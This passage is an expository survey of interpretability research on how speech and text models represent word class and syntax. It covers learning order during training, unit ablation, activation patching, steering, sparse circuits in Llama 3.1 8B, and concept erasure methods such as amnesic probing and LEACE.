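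The same control models also change how the other two scores should be interpreted. On noun meanings, the English model scored 0.10. Speech models of the same size trained on music and everyday sounds scored 0.07, and a larger French model scored 0.13, although none of these had learned English words. *Dog* and *hunting dog* are close in WordNet and also share a word, so a model can place them together by sound alone. Most of the speech models' score for meaning therefore came from acoustics. Learning English had a smaller effect, since the English model recognised 89% of the large noun categories better than a control model did.

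The control models scored well on sentence structure by linking each word to its neighbours. Many words depend on the word beside them, so a simple chain resembles the real tree. Orhan and colleagues compared each model's distances with both. The control models matched the chain and the tree about equally, while the English models matched the tree better. De Heer Kloots and colleagues found that their Dutch models also matched the tree better, but the difference took time to develop, and their baseline matched the chain better. The high score from linking neighbouring words may also have made sentence structure appear later, since the Dutch models had a higher baseline to exceed.

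During training, the English speech model learned phonemes first, then some word meaning, then sentence structure. Most of the score for meaning came from sound, so its place in this order is weak evidence of when the model learned what words mean. The timing is also uncertain. Orhan and colleagues put the emergence of phonemes at about 90,000 steps, whereas in the Dutch models phonemes overtook the baseline at about 10,000. Orhan and colleagues also estimate that each stage needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before. That would put the second stage at about step 900,000, but their training run lasted only 400,000 steps, so "emergence" must refer to different points on the curves.

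Orhan and colleagues also examined single units, but only in the fully trained Llama 2. Information about both meaning and sentence structure was spread across most of a layer's 5,120 units. In one layer, however, the directions for sentence structure predicted more than 60% of the variation in 36 units. None of these units responded clearly more to one word class than to others, so units can specialise in grammar without specialising in nouns or verbs.

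### Comparing the order with the theory

Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that a network learns each pattern along an S-shaped curve, with stronger patterns first. A self-supervised speech model has to predict sound, so one would expect it to learn acoustics early and word class late, as the Dutch models did. The match is loose because none of these studies measured how strong the word-class pattern is in their recordings. Fitting S-shaped curves to the scores doesn't test the prediction either, because the researchers chose that shape in advance.

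In the worked example with four words, the network learned to separate nouns from verbs before it separated *dog* from *cat*. The Dutch models instead distinguished individual words before word classes, probably because a speech model can tell many words apart by their sound before it learns anything about where they occur.

Orhan and colleagues tested another prediction of the theory, that broad categories should appear before narrow ones. They found that the size of a noun category did not predict when it appeared. Groups such as primates, rodents and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs separated from cats within the carnivores. But in Saxe's formula for coherence, a category of 10 items can match one of 40 if its features distinguish it four times as strongly. More coherent categories may therefore still appear first, even if larger ones do not always do so.

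Text models are a better place to look for early grammar, because word class directly helps to predict the next word. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked the probabilities that text models gave to correct and incorrect forms, such as *books* and *book* after *I love*. In the Pythia models, the preference for correct forms began to grow within the first 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and levelled off between one and ten billion. The word vectors began to approach their final directions only after a billion tokens and settled after 100 billion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn grammatical forms before meaning. The vectors are weak evidence that meaning comes later, because they could all turn together without changing which words are similar.

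The order in which models learn from text also depends on how the text is divided. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, trained small text models on 10 million words, some reading single characters and others reading larger pieces of words. The character models learned to tell real words from invented ones, such as *monding*, before they learned grammar, while the other models learned both at the same time. Other changes seem to matter less. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared three network designs and found a consistent pattern in how closely the models' predictions followed word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning during training.

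### Does one stage cause the next?

The order in which a model learns words and their classes doesn't by itself show that it has to recognise words first, although it may have to. Saxe's network learns two patterns in a fixed order even though neither depends on the other. In the four-word language, it learns the noun–verb pattern well before the *dog*–*cat* pattern, but each pattern's learning time depends only on its own strength and starting value. Removing the noun–verb pattern from the data wouldn't change how long the *dog*–*cat* pattern takes to learn.

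To test whether a later stage of learning depends on an earlier one, researchers have to change the earlier stage during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, which are self-attention operations that run in parallel. In a trained model, some heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In three training runs, this specialisation appeared abruptly, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on a test of choosing grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones.

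The team then added a term to the training objective:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)

Here L₀ is the usual error in predicting missing words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between two words that are linked in the sentence's dependency tree. A positive λ penalises such attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Attention between linked words | Prediction error | Grammar test |
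|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

A constant penalty on specialised attention lowered the score on the grammar test, where guessing would give 0.5. This is better evidence that grammatical ability depends on specialised attention than the order of events, because the team caused the change. The result also matters because the amount of specialised attention did not predict grammatical ability across ordinary training runs. But more of this attention did not improve grammar and made the model's predictions worse. A brief penalty at the start of training did no harm and gave a small advantage that faded with longer training.

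The models with a constant penalty still did much better than guessing, so they must have learned some grammar in another way. The penalty also discouraged them from using words that are often the best clues to a missing word, so part of the damage may come from lost information rather than lost grammatical organisation. The experiment also concerned relations between words, not word classes. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest a similar test for speech, in which researchers would suppress information about word forms throughout training and see whether sentence structure still appears.

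### Comparisons with children

Infants also become sensitive to the sounds of their language before they master its grammar. Orhan and colleagues see a resemblance to their models, but estimate that the models need 100 to 10,000 times as much data. Their speech model took about a billion words to learn phonemes, while a child hears around 10 million in the first year. But the billion includes repetitions. At a normal reading pace, the model's roughly 900 hours of recordings contain fewer than 10 million words, about as many as the child hears, so the model must have gone through them more than a hundred times.

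Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite a 2022 study in which BERT and GPT-2 learned common function words early, whereas children's first words are mostly nouns and verbs. Comparing when children and speech models learn a category could also be misleading, because researchers test children's behaviour but use probes to examine a model's internal activity, which can change before its behaviour does. In Chen's experiment, for example, the specialised attention appeared before the model did well on the grammar test.

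Researchers also disagree about whether infants acquire basic sounds before larger units or use familiar words and phrases to help identify the sounds. First-round HuBERT looks more like the first account and second-round HuBERT more like the second, but the difference comes from the targets that engineers chose. Neither model can settle the question without evidence about what drives learning in infants. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* calls the connection between speech models and formal theories of development "somewhat superficial".

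## Changing units to test whether the network uses them

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read, researchers change its units' activity and see whether the output changes. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did this for grammatical number (singular or plural) in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*.

They studied a recurrent network that had learned from Wikipedia to predict the next word. It has two hidden layers of 650 LSTM units each. In the hardest test sentences, a noun of the other number stands between the subject and its verb, as in *the boys near the car greet the guy*. The network succeeds if, after *car*, it gives *greet* a higher probability than *greets*. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. Only two of them, units 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy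 on the hard sentences down to about the level of guessing:

| Start of the sentence | Complete network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |

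"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Removing unit 776 hurt accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only on sentences with singular subjects. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%.

The network's weights show how the two units work. At each word, the value C in an LSTM memory cell changes according to

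Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ

where C̃ is a new value calculated from the current input, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. With f at 1 and i at 0, the cell keeps its old value. The gates of both number units come close to this between the subject and the verb, so *car* does not overwrite the number of *boys*. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject until the verb. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong, and they push f towards 1 and i towards 0. The weights therefore support what the ablation suggested, and Lakretz and colleagues found the same main results in networks trained from other random starts.

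In short sentences such as *the boy greets the guy*, however, removing any single unit did no harm. A probe could also read the subject's number from the other units, but their activity switched to the number of the next noun as soon as one appeared. Ten of these units had outgoing weights that separated singular from plural verbs, and removing all ten harmed performance on the short sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

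### Zeroing, averaging, swapping and steering

Lakretz and colleagues used zero ablation, which can show that a network depends on a unit, provided that zero is a normal value for that unit. If a unit's activation is always 5, it carries no information about the input, but the next layer's weights have adjusted to the constant. Setting the unit to zero would disturb every output, so a researcher might mistake the unit for an important one. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, which here is 5, so nothing changes.

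A unit's average can also be a value it never takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 for half of all words and at 10 for the rest has an average of 5. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units in an image network to their average hurt performance more than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that the network used ReLU, which leaves many units at exactly zero for many inputs.

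Swapping activations, usually called activation patching, gives a unit only values that it takes on real inputs. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as *the boys near the car* and *the boy near the car*, and copies a unit's activation from the first run into the second. If this changes the predicted verb from *greets* to *greet*, the unit carries at least part of the difference between the two inputs. The combination of activations may be unnatural, because the rest of the network still has the activity for a singular subject.

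In steering, the researcher multiplies a unit's activation by a chosen number, or adds a multiple of some direction to a whole layer:

a′ = αa  or  h′ = h + αv

Steering can show that changing a unit is enough to alter the output, but not that the network normally relies on that unit. Radford and colleagues, for example, made a network write favourable reviews by holding one unit at a fixed value. When α is large, the activity may also be far from anything that occurred in training, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the unit's usual role.

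### Agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Two units in the 2019 network carried grammatical number across a phrase. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units responsible for agreement in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same layout as the Llama-3-8B model described earlier.

The test used pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural. For example, *the parents* takes *are* and *the parent* takes *is*. Other pairs put a phrase or clause before the verb, as in *the secretaries near the cars*, which takes *have*. Each of the four sentence types had 300 pairs for finding the units and 40 for testing them. The measure m was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

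To rank the units, the researchers estimated how much each contributed to m:

contribution = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation for the original sentence and a′ is its activation for the other member of the pair. The gradient ∂m/∂a can change a lot between a′ and a, so one method averages it over ten steps between the two values. A newer method, RelP, calculates it once, on a version of the model in which fixed multipliers replace the non-linear functions. The units with the largest contributions form the circuit, the part of the model that is thought to produce the agreement.

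Arora and colleagues then tested the circuit on the original model by mean ablation:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

m_full is the value of m for the complete model, and m_none is its value when all the candidate units are set to their averages. For m_circuit, only the units outside the circuit are set to their averages, and for m_rest, only those inside it. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because m_circuit equals m_full, and a completeness of 0, because m_rest equals m_none. Suppose m_full is 5 and m_none is 1. If m_circuit is 4.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If m_rest is 1.2, its completeness is 0.05.

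With RelP, about 200 units were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. A unit at two different words counts as two, so the number of distinct units may be smaller. The count also excludes self-attention, which keeps running during the test and can carry information from the subject to the verb. The test sentences followed the same templates as those used to find the units, so it is unclear whether the same 200 would be enough in ordinary text.

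The size of a circuit depends on where in the feed-forward layer one measures. The layer first computes 14,336 activations with a non-linear function. A matrix called the output projection then mixes them into a shorter list of numbers, which is the layer's output. Many earlier studies of circuits measured this output. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the projection, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. This fits the theory that non-linear functions make a network more likely to represent a property in a single unit. Two models from Google's Gemma 2 family gave similar results.

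The researchers also examined the units in a larger circuit for sentences like *the secretaries near the cars*. These were among the most important:

| Unit | Inputs with the strongest activity |
|---|---|
| Layer 17, unit 4140 | positive at plurals in several languages, such as *EVs* |
| Layer 19, unit 12056 | negative at English plural subjects, such as *they*; positive, less clearly, at Spanish and Portuguese verb forms |
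| Layer 29, unit 10537 | positive or negative before forms of *be* in several languages |
| Layer 30, unit 11158 | positive at English *it*; negative at various Russian nouns and pronouns |

At the subject, the important units were mostly in the middle layers and related to the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, many were in the final layers and related to the form of the coming verb. The labels come from the inputs that activate each unit most. This method can mislead, as it did for unit 221 in BERT. Arora and colleagues describe unit 4140 as responding to plural nouns, but one of its top examples is *sinimi*, a plural form of the Russian adjective for "deep blue", so the unit may track plurals of any word class.

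They also steered a single unit in the version of Llama trained for conversation, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 while the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from *Austin* to *Texas*.

### Are single units the wrong level?

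For agreement in Llama, circuits made of ordinary units were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and they avoided the errors an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the activity. The autoencoder was therefore unnecessary in this case, although many researchers use its features because they think superposition makes single units the wrong level for analysing a network.

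The finding also casts doubt on some earlier negative results. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT's units were no easier to interpret than random directions, and Orhan and colleagues found no word-class units in Llama 2. Both studied the numbers that one block passes to the next, which come after the output projection. Searching the inner units might have given different results.

But none of the 200 units is by itself "the plural unit" of Llama in the way that unit 776 was in the recurrent network. Listing them also explains little about how they work together. When Arora and colleagues tried to describe the connections among the 1,000 most important units, they needed about 100,000 of them to get faithfulness above 80%. Single units still seem to be a reasonable level at which to intervene, even if a category involves a few hundred of them.

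### Selective units and spare copies

A selective unit is not necessarily important. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity in image networks as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred category and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then set units to zero and recorded how much the network's error grew. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In one that recognised small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

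Morcos and colleagues measured damage by the error over all images. If a unit matters for only one category out of a thousand, removing it can barely change that error. Their result is therefore compatible with the experiment cited by Gale and colleagues, in which removing highly selective units mainly harmed performance on the categories those units were selective for. The categories were also the networks' training labels, and Morcos and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for other properties.

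Removing one unit can also have no effect because another does the same job. Suppose two units both output 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and the next layer treats a word as a noun if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both leaves the next layer treating no word as a noun. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports such a pattern. Removing one unit at a time confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues, but when many were removed together, selectivity appeared to be beneficial.

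Ablation also tests only the finished network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that the network was trained with the removed unit in place, so removing it cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units. To test this, researchers have to alter selectivity during training, as Chen and colleagues altered attention in BERT. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that units selective for image categories are important for learning early in training.

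### Erasing word class from text models

Removing units one by one cannot cleanly erase a distributed code. In the two-unit example from the first section, the nouns had activations of (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1), and the verbs had (0.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.3). The direction w = (1, −1) separates the classes, and one can subtract each word's component along it:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

This moves the first noun and the first verb to (0.8, 0.8), and the second noun and the second verb to (0.2, 0.2). Nouns and verbs are now indistinguishable, but the difference between the two nouns is intact.

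Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this method to BERT's last layer. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated both steps until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still produce the right word from what was left, and compared this with the removal of equally many random directions:

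| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct before | Words correct after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing word class did far more harm than removing random directions, so BERT appears to use it. A probe could read phrase boundaries almost as easily as word class, but removing them did no harm. BERT may have used them only in earlier layers. Across all six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy on a property was practically unrelated to the harm done by removing it.

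In this test BERT could see the word it had to produce. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about word class cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners such as *the*, but by 12 for verbs and 9 for nouns. BERT often replaced a function word with a content word, for example *and* with *rotate*. When the researchers removed only the distinction between nouns and all other words, overall accuracy fell by about one point. The large drop in the table is therefore weak evidence that BERT relies on a noun category.

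The method also removed much more than word class. To erase 12 classes, it removed 264 of the layer's 768 directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with two methods that remove only 12 directions. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.9% with one method and to 90.2% with the other, while removing 12 random directions made almost no difference. The drop was again mainly on function words. BERT still appears to use word class at this layer, but much less than the original figures suggested.

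*LEACE* (2023) introduced one of the two methods. The method relies on a proof that a linear probe can do no better than guessing if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. It makes the smallest change to the activations that makes these averages equal, and the change is small enough to apply at every layer of a model at once. For LLaMA 7B, an earlier text model from Meta, erasing word class this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

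Some of the damage must have a cause other than the loss of word class. A predictor that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each word or word piece has an error of 2.66 bits per byte on the text used for the Pythia models. After the erasure, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights had an error of 3.57 bits per byte. Losing word class should not make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context, so the altered activity probably disrupted other computations as well.

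Erasing word class from a single layer has the opposite problem, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed word class from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. When they removed it from a layer after the seventh, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. Later layers can rebuild the class because the method erases only what a linear probe can read and leaves other traces, such as the identity of the word. So even if removing word class from an early layer doesn't change the output, the model may still use it.

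### Interventions in speech models

*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, the 2024 study that found units for phonemes, gender and pitch, also reports tests of whether those units matter, though it directly removed only the gender units. The researchers set the selected units' outgoing weights to zero in MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT that they had fine-tuned to identify speakers. Removing the units for male voices raised the error rate by 22.4 percentage points for men and 2.2 for women. Removing those for female voices raised it by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. The smaller increase for the other gender, which serves as a control, shows that the damage was specific rather than a general breakdown.

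For phonemes and pitch, the evidence is less direct. The researchers deleted about 80% of the feed-forward units, kept those linked to the three properties, and trained the model further. The resulting model was better at recognising phonemes and reconstructing pitch than one that had kept the units with the largest weights. This suggests that the selected units are useful, but the remaining units may have taken on new roles during the further training.

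Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on wav2vec 2.0 in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*. They deleted about three quarters of its inner units in one step, which reduced accuracy in identifying speakers from 75.2% to 63.4%. When they spared units linked to the speaker and to broad types of sound, accuracy fell only to 70.7%. Sparing these units did not improve phoneme recognition, where the error rate was about 11% either way. Sparing the property neurons from the 2024 study instead reduced the error rate to 9.7%.

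In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) intervened in the large version of Whisper, a complete speech recogniser. They created 700 spoken sentences in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more likely one, such as *white lice* instead of *white rice*. In 153 cases, Whisper wrote the more likely word. They then replaced the activity of parts of the network, one at a time, with activity recorded while Whisper processed white noise. Interventions in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and interventions in the decoder did so in 126.

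Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains expectations based on context. That is plausible, but white noise differs from speech in every respect, so the swap cannot show which information, such as word meaning, familiar word pairs or grammar, caused the error. *Lice* and *rice* are both nouns, so word class could not have decided between them. The test also covered only sentences that Whisper had got wrong, so it does not show how often the same interventions would spoil a correct transcript.

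Whisper sometimes writes the same words over and over, and the researchers collected 102 recordings that tended to cause this. Intervening on one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, which draw on the encoder's activity, suppressed the repetition in 78% of cases.

No published study appears to have removed or altered word-class information in a speech recogniser and measured the effect on its transcripts. Aparin and colleagues removed vowel features from a speech model, but measured only a classifier's accuracy. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) counts a recogniser's wrong words by class, before and after a text model corrects them. These counts can show which classes cause errors, but not whether the recogniser uses word class to avoid them.

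Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods. They could find the noun–verb direction in a recogniser's encoder using one set of words, then erase it while the recogniser transcribes others. If the recogniser uses word class, it should confuse pairs like *road* and *rode* more often, but make far fewer additional errors on words with only one plausible spelling. Erasing the same number of random directions would show how much damage comes from the disturbance itself. Later layers might rebuild the noun–verb direction, so the researchers would have to erase it in several layers and perhaps in the decoder too.
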